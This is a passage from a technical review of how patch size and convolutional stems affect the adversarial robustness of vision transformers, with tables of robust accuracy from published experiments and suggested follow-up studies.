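| WRN-70-16 → ViT-B/2, both 2,000 epochs | +0.6 |
| Label smoothing 0 → 0.1 (ViT-B/2) | +0.6 |
| β = 5 → β = 3 (ViT-B/2) | +0.3 |
| ViT-B/2 → ViT-L/2, both 2,000 epochs | +0.9 |
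| 2,000 → 6,000 epochs (ViT-B/2) | +1.2 |
| 2,000 → 10,000 epochs (ViT-L/2) | +2.8 |
| No synthetic images → 90% synthetic images (ViT-B/2, 1,000 epochs, PGD) | +16.9 |

β belongs to TRADES, the form of adversarial training the paper uses. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's output changes under attack, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

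The synthetic images, which the researchers drew from a set of 50 million produced by a diffusion model, have by far the largest effect. They explain why this ViT-B/2 scores so much higher than ViTs trained on only the 50,000 original images. Wu and colleagues get only 56.9% under PGD without the synthetic images. The WRN-70-16 also trained on 50 million such images, so they do not explain its 0.6-point deficit.

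The optimizer also matters. The ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion, a newer optimizer, but only 75.06% with SGD, the standard choice for WideResNets. Switching a smaller WideResNet to Lion raised its robust accuracy by just 0.1 points, so a worse optimizer for the WideResNets does not explain the ViT's result.

The ViT-B/2's lead of 0.6 points over the WRN-70-16 is fragile. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so by the paired calculation the gap is distinguishable from noise only if the two models disagree on fewer than about 10% of them. The researchers also chose the value of β that gave the best test accuracy. At β = 5, the value used for the WRN-70-16, the ViT-B/2 would lead by only 0.3 points.

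This work also doesn't show that ImageNet models need very small patches. A CIFAR-10 image at P = 2 gives as many tokens as a 224-pixel image at P = 14, so a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 divides its input about as finely as an ordinary ImageNet ViT. A result at P = 2 on CIFAR-10 therefore has no direct bearing on whether P = 8 beats P = 16 on ImageNet.

A comparison with earlier CIFAR-10 ViTs at P = 4 doesn't isolate the effect of patch size either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that an adversarially trained ViT-B/4 had higher robust accuracy than a ResNet-18, about the same robust accuracy as a WRN-34-10, and much better clean accuracy than both. But that ViT-B/4 differs from Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 in training data, optimizer and training length as well as in P.

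### Normally trained models

Some of the best-known findings about patch size concern models without adversarial training. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that smaller patches made these ViTs more robust to adversarial spatial transformations, which move image content around instead of adding noise to the pixels. Smaller patches also made the models rely more on texture.

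Neither finding is strong evidence about an adversarially trained model under ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1. Spatial transformations are a different threat model, and the texture result may not hold after adversarial training, because adversarially trained networks tend to rely more on shape than ordinary networks.

Normally trained models have almost no robust accuracy at the standard radii, so patch size can have little effect on it. Before adversarial fine-tuning, the ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 CLIP encoders of Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues both scored between 0.0% and 0.1% under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on the similarity tasks. Differences between normally trained models appear only at much smaller radii or under weaker attacks.

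Conclusions about robustness can change with the training method. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* argued that normally trained ViTs resist ℓ∞ attacks better than convolutional networks. In the same paper, however, a ViT was no more robust than a large WideResNet after both were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

### Adapting pretrained weights to a new patch size

The simplest way to use a different P is to start from weights pretrained at that P. CLIP encoders are available with 32-, 16- and 14-pixel patches, and the timm library offers ordinary ViTs in several patch sizes. When no suitable weights exist, the patch-embedding matrix has to be resized, and its scale is easy to get wrong.

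Take the conversion from P = 16 to P = 4 that researchers use for CIFAR-10. For one colour channel, let w be the 256 old weights that produce one entry of the token, and let x be a 4 × 4 patch of the new image. Let B be the matrix that enlarges x to 16 × 16 by copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block. A natural goal is for the new weights w′ to give x the same value that the old weights give its enlarged copy:

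w′ · x = w · (Bx) = (Bᵀw) · x, so w′ = Bᵀw

Each new weight is then the sum of the 16 old weights in its block. Ordinary image-resizing functions compute something close to the average instead. This shrinks the image-dependent part of each token by a factor of 16 but leaves the position embedding unchanged, so the transformer layers receive nearly the same tokens for every image. Multiplying the averaged weights by (old P / new P)² corrects the scale.

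When the patch size increases from P = 16 to P = 32, copying each weight into a 2 × 2 block makes the tokens about four times too large on smooth patches, so the copies need to be divided by four.

Even with the right scale, the converted model needs further training before it can work well with its new patches. With w′ = Bᵀw, a ViT-B/4 on a 32-pixel image computes the same tokens as the original ViT-B/16 would on the image enlarged to 128 pixels. Likewise, a ViT-B/8 made from a ViT-B/16 treats a 224-pixel image as the ViT-B/16 would treat it at 448 pixels. Every object then covers four times as many tokens as it did in pretraining, each token contains a quarter of the area, and the position embeddings have to stretch from a 14 × 14 grid to 28 × 28.

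Adversarial training straight after the conversion is risky because the result depends heavily on the starting weights. When Singh and colleagues started from a well-trained clean model instead of random weights, ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose by 7.3 points for a ViT-S and by 4.5 for a ConvNeXt-T. A badly converted model could lose some of this benefit, and the loss would look like an effect of patch size when models are compared.

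A safer procedure is to train the converted model on clean images first, until its clean accuracy is close to the original's. Singh and colleagues did this after replacing the first layer of their networks with one that had no pretrained weights. They trained on clean images for 50 to 100 epochs, which brought clean accuracy to within about 1 percentage point of the original, and then started adversarial training.

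Convolutional networks can also be adapted to smaller images by reducing the strides, which lets the weights be kept without any resizing. To fine-tune a ConvNeXt with a ConvStem on CIFAR images, Singh and colleagues changed the strides from 2 to 1 in the first layers and the first downsampling block. The network then shrinks the image by a factor of 4 instead of 32, so a 32-pixel input ends as an 8 × 8 grid, close to the 7 × 7 grid that a 224-pixel input gives in the original.

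### Running a small comparison

Since the published evidence leaves the choice between nearby patch sizes open, a team with the compute for a few short training runs can learn more from its own comparison. For ImageNet, a reasonable version would be:

1. Choose ViT-B models pretrained on the same data at P = 32 and P = 16, and add P = 8 if the budget allows. Check that their clean accuracies are similar before adversarial training, and note any gap.
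2. Keep R at 224 for all of them, so that no radius needs scaling.
3. Use the same data augmentation, epochs and attack steps. Tune the learning rate separately for each P, because a value tuned at P = 16 may put the others at a disadvantage.
4. Compare the models at equal epochs and also at equal compute. A ViT-B/32 has a quarter as many patches as a ViT-B/16, so it can train for several times as many epochs on the same budget.
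5. Test under all three norms, since ℓ∞ alone would have missed most of the difference between the two CLIP encoders.
6. Repeat at least one setting with a different random seed, since a gap between patch sizes means little if two runs at the same P differ by as much.

Overlapping patches help separate the effect of P from that of N. A model with 32-pixel patches placed every 16 pixels, with padding, has the same 196 tokens as a ViT-B/16, so any difference comes from how much of the image each token covers and from the larger first layer. For a fair comparison, a standard ViT-B/32 pretrained with 49 tokens would first need clean training at the new stride.

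## Why a perturbation may spread further inside a large patch

One argument that large patches should be easier to attack concerns the PatchStem itself and does not depend on the number of tokens. The PatchStem is a single linear map over the whole patch, so a change to any pixel can alter every entry of the token before the network applies its first nonlinearity, which might have damped the change. An attacker who changes one corner of a patch therefore alters the network's only description of 1,024 pixels when P = 32, compared with 64 pixels when P = 8.

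The algebra behind the argument holds, but its link to robust accuracy is much weaker.

### How far an attacker can move one token

Take one row w of the embedding matrix, whose 3P² weights produce one entry of the token. If the attacker adds δ to the patch, the entry changes by w · δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the strongest choice is to move every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

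max |w · δ| = ε · ‖w‖₁ ≤ ε · √(3P²) · ‖w‖₂

Here ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ are the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the row. The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same magnitude. If one weight dominates the row, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is close to 1 instead of √(3P²).

If every value moved up or down by ε at random, the entry would typically change by ε · ‖w‖₂. By choosing the signs, an attacker can therefore make the change larger than this by a factor of at most √(3P²).

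An ℓ2 attacker who spends the whole budget ε₂ inside one patch can change the entry by at most ε₂ · ‖w‖₂, and P does not appear in this limit. For an ℓ1 attacker, the limit is ε₁ times the largest single weight. When all weights have the same size, that weight is ‖w‖₂ / √(3P²), so for a given ‖w‖₂ a larger patch lowers the limit. The ℓ1 attacker also has to change at least 75 values to spend a budget of 75.

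The table gives the largest possible change to one entry for a row with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and weights of equal size.

| P | Colour values per patch | √(3P²) | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 768 | 27.7 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 192 | 13.9 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Doubling P doubles the possible change under ℓ∞, does not affect it under ℓ2 and halves it under ℓ1. The last ℓ1 figure does not follow this pattern because a 2×2-pixel patch has only 12 values, and the attacker can change them all as far as possible without using the whole budget.

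These limits apply to one entry at a time, and a single δ cannot line up with all 768 rows of the matrix. Suppose the rows are perpendicular and each has length 1, which is possible at P = 16 and P = 32. At P = 16, the ℓ∞ attacker can then move one entry by up to 27.7ε, or all 768 entries by about ε each. At P = 32, the attacker can move one entry by up to 55.4ε, or all 768 by about 2ε each. Both figures still double with the patch side, but the typical entry moves far less than the single-row limit.

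### What the bound leaves out

The effect of a perturbation depends on its size relative to w · x, the value the clean patch produces, which can also grow with P. For example, a row of equal positive weights measures brightness. For a mid-grey patch with all values at 0.5, the clean entry is 0.5 · √(3P²) and the largest change an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can make to it is (4/255) · √(3P²), so the change is about 3% of the clean entry at every patch size.

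A row that responds to fine texture has positive and negative weights that cancel on smooth patches, so the clean entry is small while the attacker's change stays as large as before. Which kind of row dominates depends on training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* gives some indication for normally trained models, using only the fine-grained (high-frequency) part of an ℓ∞ perturbation built at a radius of 0.01. Under this perturbation, a ViT-B/16 classified 33.4% of the images correctly, against 3.3% for a ResNet-50, so the ViT seems to rely much less on fine texture even though its first layer is one large linear map.

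**The whole-image budget does not depend on P.** A standard ℓ∞ attack perturbs every patch, not just one. For the whole image, the attacker's possible change to a given row's entries, added up over the tokens as a root of squares, is proportional to

√N · √(3P²) = √(3R²)

which is 388 at R = 224 for any P. With P = 32 there are 49 tokens that can each move a lot, and with P = 8 there are 784 that can each move a quarter as much.

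*CertViT* (2023) describes the classic way to bound how much a network's output can change under an ℓ2 perturbation, which is to multiply together the spectral norms (largest stretching factors) of the layers' weight matrices. The PatchStem applies the same matrix to each patch separately, so its spectral norm is the same for the whole image as for one patch. Patch size P therefore affects this bound only if it changes the spectral norms that training produces. Input resolution does enter the calculation for ℓ∞ perturbations.

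**Later layers recombine tokens.** A small patch contains a change only until the first attention layer, which can pass it on to every other token. If the changed region covers whole patches, the share of tokens altered depends on the region's area. Rewriting a 32 × 32 region alters one token in 49 at P = 32 and four in 196 at P = 16, which is 2% in both cases. If the region is smaller than a patch, the share also depends on patch size. Rewriting an 8 × 8 square alters one token in 49 at P = 32 but only one in 784 at P = 8.

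Adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations can reshape w because it encourages a small ‖w‖₁. The network could achieve this with smaller weights, or with rows that depend on only a few pixels, for which the factor √(3P²) mostly disappears.

If training holds ‖w‖₁ at the same level for every P and the weights stay roughly equal in size, the ℓ∞ change is the same for all patch sizes, while ‖w‖₂ ≈ ‖w‖₁ / √(3P²) halves each time P doubles. The model with larger patches would then do no worse under ℓ∞ and better under ℓ2. The two CLIP encoders compared earlier behaved this way on the similarity tasks, though this could be a coincidence. Computing ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ for every row of the two encoders would take minutes and would show whether this explanation is possible.

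Croce and Hein offer a related conjecture for why ℓ2 robustness jumped when they gave a ResNet a first layer with non-overlapping patches. They suggest that processing separate groups of input values reduces the dimension of the problem. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms differ less in low dimensions, so training against attacks in one norm helps more against attacks in the other. Taken literally, this favours small patches, which have fewer values per group, but the CLIP comparison favoured large ones. Both explanations cover only the first layer, so neither deserves much confidence.

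### Checking the prediction against whole-image attacks

The only firm prediction from this argument is that an ℓ∞ attacker can move one large-patch token further than one small-patch token if rows have the same norm and evenly spread weights. Robust accuracy need not fall as P grows, because each of the four points above can cancel the effect. The argument also gives no reason to expect any loss under ℓ2 or ℓ1.

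The one direct test of the stronger claim, on normally trained models, is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. The paper includes a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

| Model | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
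|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.8 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 9.7 | 0.8 |

The ViT-B/32 keeps 9.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.005. If doubling P doubled the effect of a given radius, its accuracy there would be near zero, like that of the ViT-B/16 at 0.01. The ViT-B/32 starts 12.9 points lower in clean accuracy, but at 0.005 the gap between the models is 1.3 points, which is within the error. The large-patch model therefore loses accuracy more slowly as the radius grows. All four radii are below the usual 4/255 (about 0.016), and neither model had adversarial training, so these results rule out little more than a simple proportional effect.

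The patch experiment on the ResNet is a weaker test than it looks. A standard ResNet starts with a 7 × 7 convolution, which mixes 147 colour values. The 4-pixel patches that replaced it mix only 48, which lowers the bound from 12.1 to 6.9. If the bound mattered, ℓ∞ robustness should have improved, but it stayed about the same. When Croce and Hein then kept the patches and replaced the ReLU activation with the smoother GELU, ℓ∞ robust accuracy rose from 27.4% to 33.4%, so the layers after the first evidently matter a great deal.

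### Attacks on a single token

Attacks that may change only a small square of the image are closer to the situation in the derivation. Researchers call such a square an adversarial patch, but the term "block" is used below to avoid confusion with the model's patches. The attacker can usually set pixels inside the block to any value, so this is an unseen threat model for networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

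Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained a DeiT-small (a Small ViT with 16-pixel patches) and a ResNet-50 on clean images with the same recipe. They then measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images misclassified under attack among those both models had originally classified correctly. A perturbed 16 × 16 block that covered exactly one token fooled the DeiT-small on 61.5% of these images and the ResNet-50 on 30.6%. When the block was placed at random and usually overlapped several tokens, the DeiT-small's fooling rate fell to 47.9%.

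Alignment mattered even more when Gu and colleagues moved a perturbation without recomputing it. On DeiT-tiny, a smaller model, the perturbation still fooled the model on 29.15% of images after a 16-pixel shift, which moved it exactly onto the next token, but on only 2.54% after a one-pixel shift. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses this effect to defend DINOv2, a ViT pretrained without labels, by scoring several slightly shifted copies of each image and taking the median. An attacker who knows about the shifts can optimise against all of them at once, so only a test with such an attack would show how much robustness the defence adds.

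Both results show that the effect of a fixed perturbation depends on its alignment with the patch grid. They do not show that an aligned attack remains stronger when the attacker can recompute it for each position, or that the embedding makes the model vulnerable. Gu and colleagues report evidence against the embedding as the cause. MLP-Mixer embeds image patches as a ViT does but has no attention, and its fooling rate was 31.36%, close to the ResNet's. From this they conclude that attention causes the ViT's weakness. They also found Swin about as robust as convolutional networks and suspect that its local attention windows are the reason. Swin's smaller patches could also contribute, because a 16 × 16 block covers 16 of them.

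#### Aligned and non-aligned blocks after adversarial training

Croce and Hein recomputed the attack for each position of a 16 × 16 block on a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. They compared the 14 × 14 = 196 positions where the block covers exactly one patch with the 13 × 13 = 169 positions where it is centred on a point where four patches meet and covers a quarter of each. The block changes 256 pixels in both cases. In the derivation, an aligned block has a factor of 27.7 for one token, and a non-aligned block has a factor of 13.9 for each of four tokens. The combined factor is the same, since √4 × 13.9 = 27.7.

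The tests covered DeiT-S, ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, a transformer-like network that also contains convolutions. On the normally trained DeiT-S, perturbing blocks aligned with the patch grid raised the loss much more than perturbing non-aligned ones, but robust accuracy was 0.0% for both. After adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, the difference in loss disappeared, and the loss was highest where the block covered features of the object, whatever its alignment.

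The table shows the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained models on 1,000 images. The last column counts only images that survive both kinds of block.

| Model | Aligned | Non-aligned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-S | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

Croce and Hein see no clear trend. For DeiT-S, the last column implies that 3.3% of images survive only the aligned block and 1.1% only the non-aligned one, so the gap of 2.2 points has a paired standard error of about 0.7. The gap is probably real, which means that spreading the change over four tokens does slightly more damage than concentrating it in one. The ResNet-50 has a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction although it has no token grid, so something other than tokens, such as the number of positions available, also affects these figures. These results don't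 suggest that an adversarially trained ViT is especially weak against a change that fills one token.

#### Patch-Fool on adversarially trained models

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed an attack on ViTs that rewrites one to four whole tokens. In an appendix, they applied it to a DeiT-Ti and a ResNet-18, both before and after adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations at 4/255. They measured robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images.

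| Model | Training | Clean | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | normal | 72.02 | 4.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | normal | 71.78 | 12.66 | 2.60 | 0.12 |
| DeiT-Ti | adversarial | 66.35 | 22.48 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 60.13 | 23.48 | 11.58 | 2.69 |

Adversarial training helped both models, although neither was trained on this kind of attack. With one token changed, the ViT's deficit shrank from 8.7 points to 1.0, which is within the error. With two tokens changed, it was 5.3 points, well outside the error. A DeiT-Ti trained at radius 2/255 did slightly worse than the one trained at 4/255, with 19.75% for one token.

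Croce and Hein's results rank ViTs and convolutional networks the other way round, with 21.4% accuracy for the adversarially trained DeiT-S and 14.5% for the ResNet-50. The models differ in size and training, and the attacks differ in strength. For normally trained models, Fu and colleagues report 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50, while Croce and Hein's attack leaves 0.0% and 1.2%, though on different test images. Block attacks in this literature often fail to push accuracy to its true minimum. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reported 13.1% accuracy for a DeiT-B against a block fixed in the top-left corner, and Croce and Hein reduced this to 0%. A comparison between a ViT and a convolutional network under one such attack may therefore reflect the attack more than the models.

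All of these models have P = 16, so none of the results shows what happens when the patch size changes.

#### Changing the size and spread of the perturbation

Several experiments, all on normally trained networks, keep the model's patches fixed and vary the perturbation. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) lets the attacker change five square blocks with sides of 1, 4, 8 or 16 pixels. The ViT uses 16-pixel patches, and the test set has only 300 images.

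| Side of each block | Pixels changed | ViT | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 75.1 |
| 4 | 80 | 55.2 | 40.5 | 64.8 |
| 8 | 320 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 38.9 |
| 16 | 1,280 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 8.6 |

The researchers infer that transformers can compensate for changes that cover only part of a token. If a change anywhere in a patch spoiled the whole token, blocks much smaller than the patch should have hurt the ViT more than the ResNets, but they did not hurt it more than the ResNet-50. However, the number of changed pixels grows 256-fold down the table, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of block size relative to the token from the effect of changing more pixels. *Give Me Your Attention*, which places blocks of 8 to 16 pixels in a fixed corner, has the same problem. Smaller blocks leave higher robust accuracy, as expected, though even 8 × 8 blocks significantly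 damage some models.

Holding the number of pixels constant gives a cleaner comparison. When Joshi and colleagues let the attacker change 256 pixels anywhere in the image, the ViT kept 6.0% accuracy, compared with 13.6% when the 256 pixels had to form one 16 × 16 block. The ResNet-50 also did worse against scattered pixels, keeping 14.0% accuracy compared with 19.9% for the block.

Fu and colleagues did this in finer steps, giving the attacker a fixed number of pixels and varying how many tokens those pixels could be spread across.

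| Pixels changed | Model | 1 token | 16 tokens | All 196 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 25 | DeiT-S | 69.0 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| about 25 | ResNet-50 | 57.0 | 39.8 | 49.2 |
| about 250 | DeiT-S | 7.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| about 250 | ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

When the attacker changed 25 pixels, placing them all in one token or spreading them over the image had almost the same effect on the DeiT-S. With 250 pixels, filling one token was the least effective arrangement in the table. Using more tokens also helped the attacker when the total ℓ2 size of the change was limited. At a radius of 0.5, the DeiT-S kept 67.2% accuracy when the attacker could use one token and 53.5% with four.

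Some of this is built into the comparison, because an attacker who may use many tokens can still choose to use only one. A perfect attack could therefore never do worse when allowed more tokens. The rise from 1.4% to 3.6% for the DeiT-S shows that the search was imperfect. Even so, the results do not support the idea that concentrating a change in one token is the most efficient way to attack a ViT.

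### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The hypothesis is about how many pixels the network mixes before its first nonlinearity, so an experiment should vary that number and keep everything else fixed. Comparing a ViT-B/32 with a ViT-B/16 does not do this, because their token counts also differ.

One way is to keep P = 16 and R = 224 and divide each patch into smaller squares. Each square gets its own linear map and a nonlinearity φ, and the token is the sum of the results:

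token = φ(W₁x₁) + φ(W₂x₂) + … + φ(Wₘxₘ)

With m = 1, 4 and 16, the squares are 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. All three versions have 196 tokens, the same transformer and the same number of weights in the first layer. Only the number of colour values each linear map takes in changes, from 768 to 192 to 48. The ConvStem results test this only partially, because a ConvStem keeps the token count but also adds depth and overlapping filters.

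A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Train each version on clean images until their clean accuracies match, then train all of them against ℓ∞ at 4/255 with the same recipe and at least two random seeds.
2. Run AutoAttack under all three norms.
3. Attack with blocks of 256 pixels, aligned and non-aligned, and recompute the perturbation at every position.
4. Record ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ for the rows of each first layer, to see whether training has already removed the factor √(3P²).
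5. Repeat with P = 32, where the hypothesis predicts a larger effect.

If the hypothesis is right, ℓ∞ robust accuracy should rise as the squares shrink, and rise more at P = 32 than at P = 16. If robust accuracy stays flat while ordinary ViTs with different P still differ, the token count or the pretrained weights are more likely to explain the difference.

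## Changing the first layer while keeping the token count

In the published experiments closest to the split-patch test, a ConvStem replaces the PatchStem and yields the same 196 tokens. In adversarially trained ViT-S models on ImageNet, this change raised robust accuracy under all three norms, with the largest gains under the two not used in training. The gain is smaller in larger models and depends on the rest of the training recipe.

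### From pixels to 196 tokens in four steps

The PatchStem is a convolution whose 16 × 16 kernel moves 16 pixels at a time. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) pointed out that convolutional networks rarely start with such a large kernel and stride. They replaced it with a stack of 3 × 3 convolutions, most of which move 2 pixels at a time and so halve the grid's height and width. Singh and colleagues use four of these layers in their ViT-S, whose tokens have 384 entries. The operation counts below follow from the layer shapes.

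| Layer | Output grid | Output channels | Pixels behind each output | Operations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 48 | 3 × 3 | 16 |
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 96 | 7 × 7 | 130 |
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 15 × 15 | 130 |
| 3 × 3, stride 2 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 31 × 31 | 130 |
| 1 × 1, stride 1 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 31 × 31 | 29 |
| PatchStem, for comparison | 14 × 14 | 384 | 16 × 16 | 58 |

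After each 3 × 3 layer, a normalisation step rescales the values at each position to a common mean and spread, and a GELU follows. The 1 × 1 layer only remixes the 384 channels at each position, and its outputs are the tokens. The transformer blocks, the class token and the position embeddings are unchanged.

Replacing PatchStem with a convolutional stem reduces the input to each first-layer filter from 768 colour values to 27 (3 × 3 × 3). It also adds nonlinearities and normalisation before the first attention layer. Each token then depends on a 31 × 31-pixel square, and the squares of neighbouring tokens overlap because they start 16 pixels apart.

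The ConvStem needs about 0.38 billion more operations than the PatchStem, which raises the ViT-S total by 8%, from 4.61 to 4.99 billion FLOPs. The increase is roughly the number of operations in one of the model's 12 transformer blocks. Xiao and colleagues removed a block to keep the total constant, but Singh and colleagues kept all 12.

The ConvStem was originally meant to make ViTs easier to train, not to improve robustness. In ordinary training, Xiao and colleagues found that a ViT with a ConvStem converges faster, can be trained with SGD as well as AdamW (the usual optimizer for ViTs), and gains 1 to 2 points of ImageNet accuracy at the same FLOPs. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) makes a similar claim for a different stem, which ends in an 8 × 8 projection. Adversarial training is harder to optimise than ordinary training, so Singh and colleagues tested whether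 a ConvStem would help there too.

### The gain for a ViT-S

Singh and colleagues trained each version of the ViT-S against two-step ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and improved the recipe one stage at a time. Each cell shows robust accuracy with a PatchStem first and a ConvStem second.

| Recipe | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 31.8 → 34.4 | 35.5 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 20.4 |
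| Starting weights from a clean model | 39.1 → 44.3 | 34.5 → 47.1 | 12.6 → 23.2 |
| Heavy data augmentation added | 39.2 → 44.0 | 37.3 → 47.1 | 16.2 → 25.9 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0 → 48.1 | 37.5 → 50.4 | 15.1 → 26.7 |

Clean accuracy also rose in the last row, from 69.2% to 72.5%. Every gain in the table is much larger than the sampling error for 5,000 images.

The ConvStem's ℓ2 gain grew from 3.7 to 12.6 points when Singh and colleagues started from clean models instead of from scratch. This suggests that the ConvStem does more than make training from scratch easier, since good starting weights should have reduced that advantage.

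The ConvStem's 8% increase in FLOPs explains little of its 4.8-point gain in ℓ∞ robust accuracy. With a PatchStem, going from the ViT-S to the ViT-M increases FLOPs by 74% and raises ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 8 points in the 50-epoch runs. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of FLOPs, 8% more FLOPs would add about 1 point. This estimate is rough because the two sizes also started from differently trained weights.

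### Larger ViTs and hierarchical models

The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when a ConvStem replaces a PatchStem. All models had 50 epochs of adversarial training with heavy augmentation. InternImage, a hierarchical convolutional network, already has a ConvStem, so Singh and colleagues replaced it with a PatchStem for the comparison.

| Model | Extra FLOPs | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
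|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 8.1% | +4.7 | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 4.7% | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 2.0% | +1.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 8.8% | +5.0 | +3.6 | +10.7 | +11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2.9% | −1.9 | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | about 1% | 0.0 | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 3.8% | −0.3 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| InternImage-T | not reported | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

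Under ℓ∞, the models with 16-pixel patches gain 1.6 to 4.8 points and the hierarchical models gain at most 1.0. Under the unseen norms, the smallest ViT and ConvNeXt models gain about 10 points and the Base models gain 2 or less. The ViT-B loses 1.9 points under ℓ1. This loss is probably real, because both versions of the ViT-B were tested on the same images and their results would have to differ on nearly half of them for it to be sampling noise. The ViT-M's loss could be noise, and so could the small gains of the ConvNeXt-B and InternImage.

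The shrinking gain has more to do with the PatchStem models than with the ConvStem. With a ConvStem, ℓ2 robust accuracy rises steadily with model size, from 47.1% for the ViT-S to 50.6% for the ViT-M and 54.4% for the ViT-B. With a PatchStem, it jumps from 37.3% to 49.0%, then rises to 52.1%. The PatchStem ViT-S is unusually weak, which may be due to its size or to its starting weights, since Singh and colleagues took the clean weights for the three sizes from three different training recipes.

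Even with long training, the ConvStem does not regain its large advantage at Base size. A ViT-B with a ConvStem reaches 54.7% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks after 250 epochs. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reports 53.5% for a ViT-B with a PatchStem after 300 epochs, using a different recipe.

The training recipe matters even more for the ConvNeXt-T. Trained from clean weights with only random crops, it scores 42.4% under ℓ2 with either stem. Heavy augmentation lowers the PatchStem model to 38.1% and raises the ConvStem model to 47.8%, so nearly all of the gap comes from how the two models respond to augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues, who recommend light augmentation, trained a ConvNeXt-T with a PatchStem that scores 45.3% under ℓ2 and 21.8% under ℓ1 in Singh and colleagues' tests. That recovers most of the ConvStem's advantage without changing the architecture, but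 the model reaches only 44.4% under ℓ∞, about 3 points below the 50-epoch ConvStem model.

### Kernel size, overlap and channel width

Singh and colleagues compared several stem designs to find out which part of the ConvStem matters. They started each new stem from random weights, loaded pretrained weights into the rest of the network, and went straight to adversarial training. In the ConvNeXt-T table, "7/4" means a 7 × 7 kernel with stride 4. A normalisation step and a GELU follow each new convolution.

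| ConvNeXt-T stem | Colour values per first filter | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4 (PatchStem) | 48 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| 7/4 | 147 | 69.8 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7/4, then 3/1 | 147 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| 7/2, then 3/2 | 147 | 69.6 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5/2, then 3/2 | 75 | 70.2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3/2, then 3/2 | 27 | 69.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

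Overlap alone (the 7/4 row) barely changes ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robust accuracy but adds 2.7 points under ℓ1. Splitting the downsampling into two steps has little effect with a 7 × 7 first kernel and gives large gains only when that kernel shrinks to 5 × 5 or 3 × 3.

This ranking partly reflects how well each stem trains adversarially without clean training first. The table shows gaps of 3.6 points under ℓ2 and 6.5 points under ℓ1 between the last two stems, but the difference became negligible under every norm when Singh and colleagues gave both stems clean training before adversarial training. The PatchStem row exactly matches the fully pretrained model's scores, so the baseline seems to have had a trained first layer when the other stems did not.

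The ViT-S results suggest a different conclusion. In this table, the numbers before each slash are output channel counts, and "7 × 7" marks layers with a 7 × 7 kernel and stride 4. The other downsampling layers have 3 × 3 kernels and stride 2.

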